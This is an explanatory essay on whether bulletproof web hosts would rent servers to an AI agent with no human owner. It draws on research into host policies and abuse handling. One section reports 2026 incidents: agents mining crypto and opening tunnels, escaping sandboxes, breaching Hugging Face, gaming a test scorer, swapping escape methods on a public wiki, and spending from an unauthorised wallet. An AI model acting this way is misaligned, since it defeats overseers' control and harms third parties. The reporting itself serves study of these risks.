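# Whether bulletproof hosts would knowingly serve an AI agent with no human owner

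## Bulletproof hosting and AI agents without an owner

A web host rents out computers connected to the internet. The customer gets a whole machine or a share of one (a virtual server), along with an internet address, power and a network connection. Most hosts cut off a customer who uses the machine to send spam or steal passwords. A bulletproof host knowingly lets customers run abusive services and helps them stay online despite complaints. In February 2025, for example, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a bulletproof host in Barnaul, Russia, for providing servers to affiliates of the ransomware group LockBit.

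The known customers of these hosts are people. AI agents are programs in which a language model picks the next step and carries it out with software tools, and one with no human owner might also become a customer. No report of such a rental was known as of mid-October 2026, so how a bulletproof host would treat such an agent has to be inferred from how these hosts treat human customers.

### Why ordinary hosts act on complaints

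An abuse report is a complaint to a host about something one of its servers is doing or storing. The sender might be a bank that has found a copy of its login page, or a security firm that has traced a virus to the server. The sender looks up which network the server's IP address belongs to, writes to that network's abuse contact and attaches evidence. At an ordinary host, someone checks the claim and warns the customer, removes the material or suspends the server.

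Hosts have commercial reasons to act on abuse. The Spamhaus Project, a non-profit that monitors spam and cybercrime, publishes blocklists of internet addresses from which other networks refuse mail or traffic. A listing can affect many customers besides the one who caused it. *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting* (Arnold, 2025) recounts that abuse at several IP brokers, firms that rent out internet addresses, grew so bad that Spamhaus listed entire blocks of their addresses. An innocent business with an address in such a block has its mail rejected and moves to another provider.

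A host also depends on upstream providers, which supply its servers or internet connection and can disconnect it. In November 2008, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric disconnected McColo, a host behind a large share of the world's spam, after Washington Post reporter Brian Krebs exposed what its customers were doing.

### Enabling abuse and resisting takedown

Spamhaus defines bulletproof hosting as services that come with "explicit or tacit actions not to disconnect customers who spam or engage in cybercrime". The word "tacit" means the definition also covers hosts that make no promise but never disconnect anyone.

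A bulletproof host both enables abuse and resists takedown. Any cheap host with one overworked abuse desk enables some abuse by accident, but it is not bulletproof, because it does remove phishing pages, even if late. A host that shelters a dissident newspaper from a government's demands resists takedown, but it is not bulletproof either, because the newspaper is not abuse. A bulletproof host takes money from criminals and works to keep their servers reachable, moving them to new addresses if necessary.

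How a bulletproof host does so depends on what it owns. The simplest kind, which Arnold calls "monolithic", owns its network and sometimes everything from the building to the virtual servers. Some monolithic hosts connect directly at major internet exchange points and buy capacity from several large carriers that vet customers loosely, so losing one carrier does not take them offline. The building is the weak spot, because police can find it and moving out is slow and expensive. Spamhaus expects these hosts to survive mainly where law enforcement is less effective, especially in Russia.

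Most of the bulletproof hosts that Spamhaus tracks are resellers. They obtain servers, IP addresses and connectivity from other firms, many of them legitimate, and resell them as a package. Arnold describes one such host in the Netherlands, now defunct. Legally, it was a disposable American shell company with anonymous directors. It kept its machines in another company's data centre, leased addresses from several brokers and bought its internet connection through the data centre's operator. When a broker takes its addresses back, a host like this leases others and keeps operating.

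The layers also wear out the person who complains. In Arnold's sketch of a typical exchange, the data centre operator refers the complaint to the firm that keeps machines there, and that firm refers it to the server's owner. The owner only rents out virtual servers, does not vet customers, and knows this customer only by an email address and a cryptocurrency wallet. The upstream provider replies that it only carries traffic. Some of these parties may be the same people under different company names. Spamhaus knows of cases in which a supplier passed police requests on to the bulletproof host's operators.

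A marketplace of resellers splits the work further. Its operator runs a website where independent sellers offer servers they have rented from ordinary hosts. The operator takes the payment, handles support and keeps a commission. The customer deals with the marketplace, the marketplace with the seller, and the seller with the firm that owns the machine, which may not know what it is used for.

This difference affects who knows that a customer is unusual. When one company owns everything, the same people take the money, run the server and receive the complaints, so the company knows whatever any of them learns about the customer. In a marketplace, the seller may learn something that the operator never hears, or vice versa.

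### Four cases of ownerlessness

An ownerless agent is an AI system that acts over long periods without any person or organisation directing it, paying for it or taking responsibility for it. All three conditions must hold, so an agent that nobody directs but that a company may still be paying for is not ownerless. An ownerless agent, or something that looks just like one, could come to a host in four ways.

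- The agent escapes its developer. A copy of the model, or of the program that runs it, ends up on machines that the developer does not control. The developer still exists and may want the agent stopped, and a court might yet hold the company answerable. But nobody directs the agent or pays its bills.
- Someone releases the agent on purpose and then abandons it. A hobbyist, say, gives it a goal and some money and never looks at it again.
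- The owner dies or vanishes. The agent's behaviour need not change at all on that day. It continues with its last instructions until the money runs out or an account expires.
- The owner is hiding. A person directs the agent, or at least collects what it earns, and has taken care that nobody can find out who they are.

An agent with a hidden owner does not meet the definition, but it is the most likely of the four to appear, because criminal customers already hide who they are. Such an agent can closely resemble one with no owner. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes a recent malicious agent that the security firm Symantec caught with a decoy system. The agent's instructions authorised up to 100,000 steps without human approval. It looked for exposed AI systems, took them over, stole credentials and installed software that mines cryptocurrency,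 and the victims bore the computing costs. So nobody directed it for long stretches and its makers paid little to run it, but somebody had written its instructions, and the mining was for somebody's benefit.

A host sees a customer's email address, payment, logins and network traffic, and these can look the same whether an agent has a hidden owner or has escaped, been abandoned or been orphaned. Never writing to support doesn't prove that an agent has no owner, since human criminals keep quiet too, and neither does activity at all hours, since people automate their servers.

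A host would learn little by asking an agent whether it has an owner, since a hidden owner can instruct the agent to say it has none, and an agent without an owner can give a human name. Ownership is also easier to prove than its absence, because an owner can show control of the account, while the host would have to rule out everyone to establish that no owner exists. An escaped agent is a partial exception, because its developer may notice the loss and publish the addresses where the agent is running. The host would then most likely find out through an abuse report.

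An agent may rent only a small server to store its files and send its messages, while the model that makes its decisions runs on other hardware. The question therefore covers any machine an agent rents, even if little of the agent runs on it.

### How close such a customer is

*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates four things that people lump together as "rogue AI": breaking into systems, breaking out of containment, full escape, and infiltration by an insider. On October 9, Sourbut counted the first two as having happened and the other two as hypothetical. The incidents that drew the most attention in 2026 support this assessment. In each, agents reached computers that their developers had not meant them to use, and the agents could be attributed to a company.

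ROME is an experimental AI agent. Axios, in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, described the research team behind it as affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud company. The team's paper, *Let It Flow*, appeared on December 31, 2025, and made the news the following year. The team was training the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and the training strengthens the behavior that scores well.

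Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including probes of the internal network and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder. The alerts recurred irregularly over several training runs. The researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training logs and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

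The agent had diverted some of the graphics processors meant for training to mining. It had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. This kind of connection starts from the inside, so a firewall that blocks incoming connections does not stop it, and the machine at the far end can then send commands back in. No task prompt had included instructions to mine or open a tunnel, and the researchers attributed both to side effects of the training. According to the paper, the behaviour occurred during training, although Live Science reported in *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* that it had not.

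The tunnel is relevant to hosting because it needs a machine at the other end, which could be a rented server. The researchers do not identify who ran that machine, and their account mentions no rental or payment, so there is little reason to conclude that the agent acquired a server.

OpenAI's agents got much further in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the open internet and, in most cases, away from one another. They found that they could leave notes in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and use it to send requests to the internet.

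Their test, ExploitGym, contained 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were stuck went looking for solutions elsewhere. On July 9 one of them took control of a customer's application on Modal, an AI cloud platform, and gained a base for later attacks. On July 10 an agent shared 14 Hugging Face credentials that it had pieced together from public sources. Two days later agents had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's server clusters.

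*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides some outside confirmation, based on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents were involved, all in separate sandboxes, and described days of joint effort to trick the test's scorer into accepting cheats.

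OpenAI's agents only partly met one of the three conditions for an ownerless agent, that no human directs it. OpenAI did write of dangerous actions "that no human directed", but Axios, in *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, summed up dozens of such breaches by observing that humans defined the objective and the agents improvised the means. Sceptics whom Ortutay (2026) interviewed for *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* made the same point more sharply; one, the computing professor Vishal Misra, said the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". OpenAI plainly filled the rest of an owner's role, since it ran the agents on its own systems and had to notify Hugging Face and explain itself in public.

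In September, news broke that OpenAI agents had turned an abandoned German wiki, where posting was free, into a message board. OpenAI had stayed quiet about this for weeks, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The news story *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reported that agents posted there under 3,700 different names over six weeks, though one agent may have used several names. They traded test answers, ways out of the sandbox, and methods for attacking the wiki and impersonating its moderators.

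OpenAI acknowledged the German wiki. Volunteers searched for the same odd names and turns of phrase elsewhere and, as Axios reported in *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, believed they had found agents' posts on at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high school chemistry class. Much of this lacks independent confirmation, and the volunteers could not connect most of the new sites to any company. They could not tell who was running the agents even though they could read everything the agents had posted, and a host would have less to read. The untraced agents may still have owners who have said nothing, so they should not be counted as ownerless.

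None of these agents is known to have rented anything. They used machines that belonged to someone else, so one could object that an agent able to break into servers doesn't need to rent them. Playtech, in *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă*, describes a test that supports this objection. In May 2026, Palisade Research found that AI models could break into vulnerable servers and install working copies of themselves. But stolen machines are unreliable. When OpenAI's staff rebuilt Artifactory in early July, they erased the agents' message board without knowing that it existed. The agents had a new one within days, but an agent that wanted to run undisturbed for months would have a reason to pay for a server, especially from a host that ignores complaints.

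The nearest case to an agent renting servers is thinly sourced. *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026), published on the small site Auton AI News, describes an agent whose operator had asked it to scan a hobbyists' network. In May 2026, the agent started five large machines on Amazon's cloud service, with no spending limit or human approval, for a job that a server costing five to ten dollars a month could have done. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours. Amazon later reduced it to $1,894, and the operator asked for donations to cover it. If the report is right, an agent can already choose and start servers, at least on an account that a person has opened and is billed for.

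In *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, Grigera Naón (2026) reported that an OpenAI research model had also paid fees from a wallet it had no permission to use, though with test tokens of little value. By mid-October 2026, no news report had described an agent renting a server with its own funds and no person's account behind the purchase. The lack of reports is weak evidence that this has never happened. Nobody has a reason to investigate a small server whose bill is paid on time, and a host that keeps only an email address and a wallet on file could have had such a customer without knowing it.

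## What bulletproof hosts forbid in writing

Bulletproof hosts also have acceptable-use policies, written lists of what customers may and may not do on their servers. Unlike ordinary hosts, they sell space for spam and phishing, but they ban the few things that could get them raided or cut off.

Kropotov, McArdle and Yarochkin, researchers at the security firm Trend Micro, argue in *The Hacker Infrastructure and Underground Hosting* (2020) that no criminal host can serve every kind of crime. What a host must refuse depends on the law where its servers are and on what its upstream providers will accept. Hosts with their own data centres have the most to lose in a raid, and the researchers found that these hosts always have a list of forbidden activities.

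Infosecurity Magazine's *Trend Micro Lifts the Lid on Bullet Proof Hosting*, a news item on an earlier Trend Micro report, summarized the usual policy as a ban on child exploitation content and on attacks against victims in the host's own country. Some hosts also ban terrorism, and some ban politics.

### Child abuse material and terrorism

The most common ban is on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Most top-tier hosts refuse it, according to *Bulletproof Hosting Services Essential for Criminal Underground Security and Anonymity* (2021), a market survey by the threat-intelligence firm Recorded Future.

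The earlier Trend Micro report, *Criminal Hideouts for Lease* (Goncharov, 2015), ranks content by "toxicity". The more illicit or malicious the content, the more dangerous it is to host and the harder it is to find a host for it. The report rates only child exploitation "very high". The "high" category covers malware, exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) and the command-and-control servers that criminals use to direct botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Spam, password-guessing tools and torrent sites are "medium". Pirated files, shops selling fake goods and pornography are "low".

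A host's location helps explain why malware, which does great damage, is rated only "high" while child exploitation material is rated "very high". A host in a country with lax laws can usually ignore foreign police who complain about a botnet. Goncharov made an exception for child exploitation, because most countries condemn it and their police work together to stop hosts that allow it. Location therefore gives those hosts much less protection. None of the hosts he looked at admitted to carrying such material, but a host that did carry it would be unlikely to say so.

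CyberBunker, a host that operated from a decommissioned NATO bunker in Germany from 2013, banned terrorism-related content as well as CSAM. Its published "Stay Online Policy", quoted by Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld (2021) in *CyberBunker 2.0*, offered to host everything but "child porn and anything related to terrorism". *CyberBunker 2.0* gives no reason for the second exception. The most likely reason is that terrorism, like CSAM, brings in agencies that have more money and more foreign partners than the average cybercrime unit, and that keep pursuing a case even when the paperwork is slow.

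Those two bans still allowed a great deal. German prosecutors linked the bunker to Flugsvamp, a drug market that allegedly handled about 90% of Sweden's online drug trade. Kopp and colleagues recovered old copies of pages from 468 domains hosted there and sorted them by hand. Many were empty or were blogs filled with automatically generated text, but others were shops selling narcotics and fake products. Traffic records from 2019 showed machines in the bunker searching more than 88,000 blocks of 256 internet addresses for a flaw in customers' routers. CyberBunker operated in a country with strong police and had promised them nothing beyond the two bans. In September 2019, 600 armed police seized the site.

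### Politics and the home-country rule

Other bans depend on where the servers are, because governments object to different things. Recorded Future found that bulletproof hosts tend to restrict a service only when it is likely to bring complaints from the authorities of the country where they host it.

According to Kropotov and colleagues, hosts in China could largely tolerate spam and network scanning that left domestic targets alone, but not political satire or gambling aimed at local players. Gambling sites for mainland players were therefore often hosted in Taiwan, and sites for Taiwanese players on the mainland. Russian hosts were strict about pornography, drugs and politics. American hosts accepted most pornography but not spam or copyright infringement. Much of this comes from criminals' posts about hosts on underground forums, so it reflects the hosts' reputations and may not match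 the law.

Anti-government sites are on the list because the local government can act against a host without help from abroad. One guide on a Russian-language forum warned hosts never to ignore a complaint from Roskomnadzor, Russia's media and telecommunications regulator. It recommended deleting or changing the offending page immediately, since the regulator could otherwise block the whole website nationwide. A bulletproof host that ignores complaints from an American bank may therefore act within the hour on a complaint about a political article.

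The home-country rule forbids customers to attack targets in the country where the host operates, and often in neighbouring countries. Goncharov saw notices on hosts' websites claiming to protect the interests of those countries, with everyone elsewhere treated as an acceptable target. One host he studied, RandServers, kept servers in Ukraine and banned attacks on any entity with ties to the country. It also banned child pornography but claimed to host anything else.

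Russian-speaking criminals often extend the rule to most of the former Soviet Union. The best-documented examples come from the hosts' customers and the forums where hosts advertise. Kropotov and colleagues reproduce the rules of CrdClub, a forum for trading stolen card data, which forbade any discussion of "work" against victims in former Soviet territory. The seller of a password-stealing program called Taurus insisted that it did not work in those countries. Goncharov reports that a software-piracy forum posted a notice banning content that could harm Russia and some Eastern European countries. Kropotov and colleagues write that many hosting platforms have the same prohibition, and that it protects forums, hosts and customers from trouble with local police.

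The home-country rule offers protection by keeping local victims, and so local police cases, to a minimum. Suppose a customer of a Russian host steals from a company in Ohio. The company complains to the FBI, which has to ask Russia for help. The Russian police have no victim of their own and little to gain from the case, so the request can go unanswered for years. If the customer steals from a company in Moscow instead, that company complains to the Moscow police, who can visit the data centre themselves. This protection doesn't require a bribe or secret agreement, although either may exist.

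Another reason Goncharov gave for the rule is that some governments sponsor or control bulletproof hosts. Recorded Future took a similar view of Media Land, the company of a host known as Yalishanda. It inferred that the host's behaviour served Russia's geopolitical aims because the Russian regulator, Roskomnadzor, could easily have disconnected Media Land but had not. The inference is weak, since a regulator might equally leave a company alone because it causes no trouble at home.

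Two recent Russian cases are consistent with the simpler explanation. In July 2026, US authorities unsealed an indictment of Yalishanda's operator, Alexander Volosovik. The US Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes* put victims' losses at more than $62 million. A Moscow court had already placed Volosovik under house arrest, but according to Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026), the Russian proceedings concerned illegal circulation of payment instruments and related financial fraud.

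The other case is Aeza, which the United States sanctioned in July 2025 for hosting ransomware and password-stealing malware, among other things. Russian authorities charged its co-founders with taking part in a criminal organisation and with large-scale drug trafficking, the news outlet VSquare reported. Aeza had hosted BlackSprut, a drug market that was advertised on an electronic billboard in Moscow in February 2023. Russia thus prosecuted a crime that was visible at home. But the authorities evidently tolerated the market for some time after the billboard appeared, so the prosecution may not reflect a consistent policy.

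A case from Ukraine is closer to what the rule is meant to prevent. In January 2020 the Ukrainian security service detained the organiser of ProHoster, a host that had operated since 2011. Recorded Future writes that customers had reportedly used ProHoster to attack strategic targets in Ukraine and international banks. The websites were still working ten months later, but the organiser's customers had reportedly attacked a country that could detain him.

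### What MaxiDed's merchants permitted

Most evidence about hosts' rules comes from advertisements and forum posts, but for one host, MaxiDed, there is also an internal database. Dutch and Thai police shut the company down in May 2018, seized its servers and arrested two men, allegedly its owner and its administrator. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) uses the records that Dutch investigators recovered, which run from January 2011 to the takedown. Because the operators could have falsified these records, the researchers checked the database against outside evidence. It matched more than two years of police wiretaps and contained every server package the researchers found in archived copies of MaxiDed's website.

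MaxiDed was a marketplace where 14 outside merchants sold servers under its name, alongside some offers of its own. Over seven years it listed 56,113 server packages, and 14,931 of them, about a quarter, explicitly allowed some kind of abuse. MaxiDed defined 12 categories of activity, and merchants ticked the ones they would accept for each package, so the acceptable-use policy in effect varied from server to server.

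Noroozian and colleagues calculated how likely a package that allowed one category was to allow each of the others. Packages that allowed address spoofing, in which a computer sends data under a forged return address, almost always allowed everything else. Packages that allowed scanning, the probing of machines across the internet, usually allowed everything except spoofing. Four other categories tended to appear together in packages that allowed neither spoofing nor scanning. The researchers used these and similar patterns to define five groups, then assigned each package to the riskiest group it qualified for.

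| Risk group | Activities that put a package in this group | Packages on offer at the takedown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | File sharing, streaming, pirated software, adult content | 404 |
| 2 | Double VPNs (traffic relayed through two servers to hide its origin), seedboxes (servers for exchanging torrents) | 630 |
| 3 | Gambling, the link-spamming program XRumer, ignoring US copyright notices, counterfeit pharmacies | 1,279 |
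| 4 | Scanning | 254 |
| 5 | Address spoofing | 354 |

Noroozian and colleagues suspect that merchants allowed only what their relations with the upstream provider could bear, since some kinds of abuse provoke more backlash than others. The ranking has little to do with how harmful an activity is. Scanning harms nobody by itself, yet it ranks above selling counterfeit medicine. A counterfeit pharmacy can trade quietly for months, while a scanner can reach thousands of networks in an afternoon, and any of them may send an abuse report. Spoofing is even worse, because attackers use it to make other people's servers flood a victim with traffic.

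MaxiDed also allowed uses that the 12 categories left out. Before the takedown, one of the researchers posed as a customer in a live chat with MaxiDed and asked for a server to run malware, spam and a botnet. The operator sent a link to a package. When the researcher objected that its description mentioned only milder uses, the operator replied, "We don't mention what you want on the public list", and later sent more links.

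Some packages came with explicit bans. One, for a server in Saudi Arabia, allowed adult sites, dating, VPNs and XRumer, but listed "Not Allowed: CP, Zoo, anti-government sites". "CP" is child pornography and "Zoo" is bestiality. The ban on anti-government sites fits a server in a monarchy that punishes dissent, but it covers only websites. It would not have prohibited a customer from using the server to attack a ministry.

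MaxiDed's operators also ran DepFile, a file-sharing business that Noroozian and colleagues describe as a major hub for distributing CSAM. DepFile sold monthly subscriptions and shared the proceeds with affiliates who brought in new subscribers. It got its servers from the operators' own marketplace, through a single customer account that never paid an invoice and eventually owed about $400,000. The researchers write that the administrators knew what DepFile carried. The ban on "CP" in the Saudi advertisement is therefore evidence of what that server's supplier would tolerate, but not of the marketplace operators' own scruples.

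Like MaxiDed, Freedom Hosting carried CSAM. Noroozian and colleagues count Freedom Hosting, an early host of hidden websites, among the well-known bulletproof hosts. Irish police arrested its operator, Eric Marques, in 2013. Both cases ended in arrests, which supports Goncharov's point about the risk, but neither suggests that the risk deters every operator.

### Rules about conduct and rules about customers

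All of these bans concern conduct. They name acts such as scanning, content such as CSAM, or targets such as Ukrainian companies. None excludes customers because of who they are, for example by admitting only adults, registered companies or people whom an existing customer recommends. As worded, the bans would apply to an ownerless agent just as they would to a person who did the same things with the same server.

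The lack of a written ban on AI agents is only weak evidence that these hosts would accept one. Goncharov published his findings in 2015, CyberBunker's policy was online in 2016, and MaxiDed closed in 2018. Nobody drafting terms at the time had reason to think about a customer that was itself a program, so the hosts had not decided to allow one. Intel 471's August 2026 review covers several newer hosts, including one that takes orders through an automated Telegram account, and does not mention AI agents as customers. But the review describes the market and does not reproduce the hosts' terms, so one of them could have a clause on AI agents.

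Criminals do sometimes screen people, though not through a host's list of bans. Kropotov and colleagues describe forums that replace the usual test for telling humans from bots with questions about mathematics, history or Soviet popular culture. One asked how many cows there were in a famous song, which a Russian speaker of the right age would recognise from a 1983 film of *Mary Poppins*. The questions are meant to keep out researchers' automated tools and people who don't share the members' background, partly so that everyone on the forum will respect the ban on attacking victims in former Soviet countries. A current language model could probably answer them, so they would do little to stop an AI agent, even though they are aimed at bots.

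Needing a referral is a more serious obstacle, because an ownerless agent could follow every rule about conduct and still have nobody to recommend it. Intel 471 expects other hosts to accept only recommended customers, and reports that one established host, ccweb, has gone private.

For hosts that take anyone who orders, the outcome depends on what the agent does. None of the bans applies to an agent that only runs its own software, storing its files on the server, sending requests to a model running elsewhere and perhaps earning money by writing code. At MaxiDed, it would not have needed a package that allowed abuse, and about 41,000 packages in the catalogue did not explicitly allow any. If the agent had escaped from its developer, the company might complain that the server held a stolen copy of its model. The closest category in the hosts' lists is pirated software, which Goncharov rated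 low in toxicity and MaxiDed's merchants commonly permitted.

Such an agent could still break the rules without meaning harm. The agent that ran up a large bill at Amazon in May 2026 had been scanning a hobbyists' network. An agent that scanned the wider internet from a MaxiDed server would have needed a package that allowed scanning, and only 565 of the 3,957 on offer at the time of the takedown did. An agent that published news summaries could break a ban on political content by summarising a political story. A human customer would face the same risk, but is more likely to know which subjects are dangerous in the server's country.

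The home-country rule does not cover fraud abroad, so it would not protect an American bank or its customers from an agent running a fake login page for the bank on a server in Russia. Phishing is a normal use of bulletproof hosting, and a host that accepts it from people has no written reason to refuse it from an agent. However, Kropotov and colleagues found that many hosts strictly forbid customers to sell or cash in stolen credit card data from their servers. Such a host might let an agent empty bank accounts but not sell card numbers. At a host like MaxiDed, the published categories did not include phishing, so the agent would have had to ask whether it was allowed.

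An agent would also have to work out what counts as abroad. RandServers operated from Ukraine but rented some of its machines in the Netherlands and Canada. To satisfy RandServers, an agent using one of the Dutch machines would have had to avoid targeting anyone with ties to Ukraine. It would have been wise to avoid Dutch victims as well, to prevent trouble with the upstream provider.

An agent that attacks a Russian bank from a Russian host breaks the home-country rule. The same attack from RandServers would have broken none of the bans that Goncharov lists, and CyberBunker's two exceptions did not cover it either. An agent that chose targets with weak defences could hit a Russian bank by accident, especially if the bank kept its servers in another country. Human criminals learn the rule from their forums, and the seller of Taurus built it into the program, but an ownerless agent may have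 had no one to tell it about the rule.

The reason for the rule would apply more strongly to an ownerless agent than to a person. When a human customer robs a Russian bank, the police can look for the customer, and the host may be able to save itself by handing over what it knows. If an ownerless agent robbed the bank, the police would have no thief to arrest, but they could still reach the people who rented it the server. Police in Ukraine reached the organiser of ProHoster even though his customers were human.

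## Which rules are enforced, and why

A host's written bans are a poor guide to what it will act on. MaxiDed's operators carried CSAM through DepFile while packages in their own catalogue forbade it. How a host handles complaints is better evidence, but outsiders rarely see this, and Noroozian and colleagues did not examine it at MaxiDed. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, NDSS security conference, February 2026) is the only detailed inside account. It analyses nine years of complaints to a Dutch host and the messages the host sent its customers. The host mostly acted on complaints from people who could damage its business and ignored most others.

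The researchers do not name the host. It has operated since the early 2000s from its own data centre in the Netherlands and has served thousands of customers, with fewer than five people handling its correspondence with them. It has changed its brand name several times and moved its registration to the Seychelles. Police, security firms and journalists have all called it bulletproof. On September 22, 2020, the Dutch fiscal investigation service raided the company and copied its records. The authorities have announced no outcome, and the company was still in business in 2025.

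### How the researchers matched complaints to messages

The records included a customer database with more than two million support tickets and two mailboxes for abuse complaints. After removing junk mail and newsletters, the researchers had 1,309,540 abuse reports, dating from August 2011 to the day of the raid. They sorted the reports by keyword, putting those with words such as "phish" or "trojan" in the malware and phishing category. When they checked 100 reports by hand, 95 were in the right category.

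The researchers then looked for client notifications, the messages in which a host passes a complaint on to the customer, and found 9,227. In 1,891 cases, staff had written to the customer in the same ticket as the complaint, so the match was certain. The other notifications were separate tickets. For each of these, the researchers searched the previous two weeks for reports that named the same IP address and had no notification yet, and they found at least one for 4,216 notifications. A single notification could cover many reports, and one covered 1,575 automated spam complaints that had arrived on the same day.

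That left 3,120 notifications with no matching complaint. The researchers assumed the complaints had gone missing and counted one report for each. When in doubt, they assumed the host had told the customer. Even so, only 34,240 reports, or 2.6% of the total, led to a notification. Most reports were copyright complaints, and without them the share was 9.7%.

The study's percentages measure how often the host reacted to a complaint, even if it only notified the customer. The share of abusive material removed could be much lower. A notified customer may delete the phishing page, move it to another server or do nothing, and the host may or may not follow up by suspending the server or ending the contract. The staff may also have handled some complaints by phone, which would leave no record, though the researchers doubt there were many.

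| Type of abuse | Reports | Share that led to a notification | Median delay before notification | Priority in industry guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM and other harmful content | 9,247 | 45.6% | 0 hours | Critical |
| Spam | 40,118 | 19.0% | 34 hours | Low |
| Botnet control and denial-of-service attacks | 9,480 | 11.1% | 27.5 hours | High |
| Malware, phishing and password guessing | 146,572 | 8.6% | 68 hours | Medium |
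| Port scanning and comment spam | 68,546 | 3.9% | 47 hours | Very low |
| Copyright and trademarks | 1,000,730 | 0.4% | 124 hours | Varies by country |

In a denial-of-service attack, computers flood a victim with traffic until it can no longer respond. The study's text gives a rate of 11.7% for these attacks, but the counts in its table work out to 11.1%. The priorities in the last column come from M3AAWG, an industry group that advises hosts on handling abuse.

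The host followed this guidance for CSAM but not for spam. M3AAWG ranks malware and phishing above spam, yet the host was more than twice as likely to pass on a spam complaint to the customer as one about malware or phishing. The number of complaints also made little difference. One customer drew 29,623 scanning reports within two years, and the host does not seem to have become more likely to pass them on.

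### Why the sender mattered

Reports from Spamhaus, the blocklist operator, led to notifications far more often than reports from other senders. The rate was 60% for its spam reports, compared with 19.0% for all spam reports. It was 83% for scanning and comment spam, compared with 3.9% overall, and 84% for botnet control servers, compared with 11.1% overall.

Spamhaus can punish a host that does nothing about spam. It first lists the IP address that sends the spam and notifies the owner of the address range. If the spam continues, it can extend the listing to a block of 256 neighbouring addresses, and eventually to the host's whole network. When other customers' mail bounces as a result, they complain to the host or demand new addresses.

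On Christmas Day 2011, the host complained to a customer whose website it had hosted for a long time, "Thousands of people can't email because of you." It admitted that it had not cared when Spamhaus listed the customer's own IP addresses, but Spamhaus had then listed several larger blocks, and finally every address the host had. After such listings, the host sometimes offered customers a temporary workaround, relaying their mail through addresses that Spamhaus had not listed.

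Level 3, a large carrier that exchanged traffic with the host, forwarded complaints to it about traffic that broke Level 3's rules. The host sent its customers 93 notifications as a result. Bijmans and colleagues suggest that it may have been afraid of losing its connection to Level 3.

Copyright complaints allow a closer comparison because senders with very different powers complained about the same offence. NetResult, a now-defunct company that sent takedown requests for rights holders, filed 126,085 reports. The researchers could link only 411 of them to any notification, and those produced four messages. When a customer asked whether American copyright law would be a problem for streaming live sports, the host replied, "DMCA is USA law. We are not in the USA."

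It treated BREIN, a private Dutch copyright watchdog, with much more respect. "We cannot afford problems with these people," it told customers, and it gave them 12 to 24 hours to fix the problem or face suspension. It also responded to lawyers' letters. When representatives of English football's Premier League complained repeatedly about one server, the host asked the customer for permission to move the server to a "more offshore" address. It had to reconsider this practice when the league took legal action in 2018.

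Cloudflare, which relays traffic between websites and their visitors, forwarded the host more than 30,000 copyright complaints from other organisations. The host had mail folders labelled "Ignore - Cloudflare", but it still acted when the original complaint came from BREIN. This is probably the best evidence in the study that the host's response depended on who made the complaint, because the complaints concerned the same kind of abuse and came through the same channel.

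Fear of consequences is only part of the explanation. Netcraft and PhishLabs, which get phishing pages taken down, cannot blocklist a host's whole network, yet 72% of Netcraft's phishing reports and 54% of PhishLabs' led to notifications. Both companies check their reports carefully and include details that make a complaint easy to act on, and Netcraft keeps checking whether the page is still online. Spamhaus also investigates before it lists an address, so some of its success may be due to the quality of its reports.

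Good evidence was not enough by itself, however. One folder, labelled "Ignore - Netcraft fakeshop", held 2,653 of Netcraft's messages.

Automated complaints were the least effective. Fail2Ban is a program that blocks an address after several failed logins and can also send a complaint to the address's owner. It generated at least 57,562 of the reports in the malware and phishing category, and the host rarely passed them on. The operator of a honeypot, a decoy system that records abuse, complained 30,467 times about spam links on blogs and never received an answer. Such reports take almost no effort to send and can flood an abuse desk. One system sent the same complaint about a denial-of-service attack every 15 seconds.

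### Child abuse material and government pressure

The 45.6% rate for CSAM is a nine-year average, and the host's behaviour changed a great deal over that period. The host forwarded 66% of reports in 2019 and 85% in 2020. Its response also depended on who sent the report and how. Reports from the British and Dutch hotlines led to notifications only 16% and 24% of the time, and reports from individuals got almost no response.

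The increase coincided with a government campaign. In a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2019), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the justice minister wrote that responding sloppily to CSAM reports, or not at all, must no longer be an option. He had started work on legislation.

The minister went further in his letter of April 2020, in the Tweede Kamer's *Kindermishandeling* (2020). The hosting industry had committed to removing reported material within 24 hours, and researchers at Delft University of Technology were measuring which hosts had known images on their servers. The minister planned to write to the 15 hosts on the researchers' list and publish the names and results. He was also preparing fines for companies that would not cooperate.

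By June the list had grown to 17 hosts, and the minister gave them until September to act. The Government of the Netherlands' *ICT companies should do more to remove child sexual abuse* (2020) reports that hosts across the industry responded by checking far more of the images on their servers against a police-backed database of known abuse material. The number checked rose from 67 million in early July to 18.2 billion by September.

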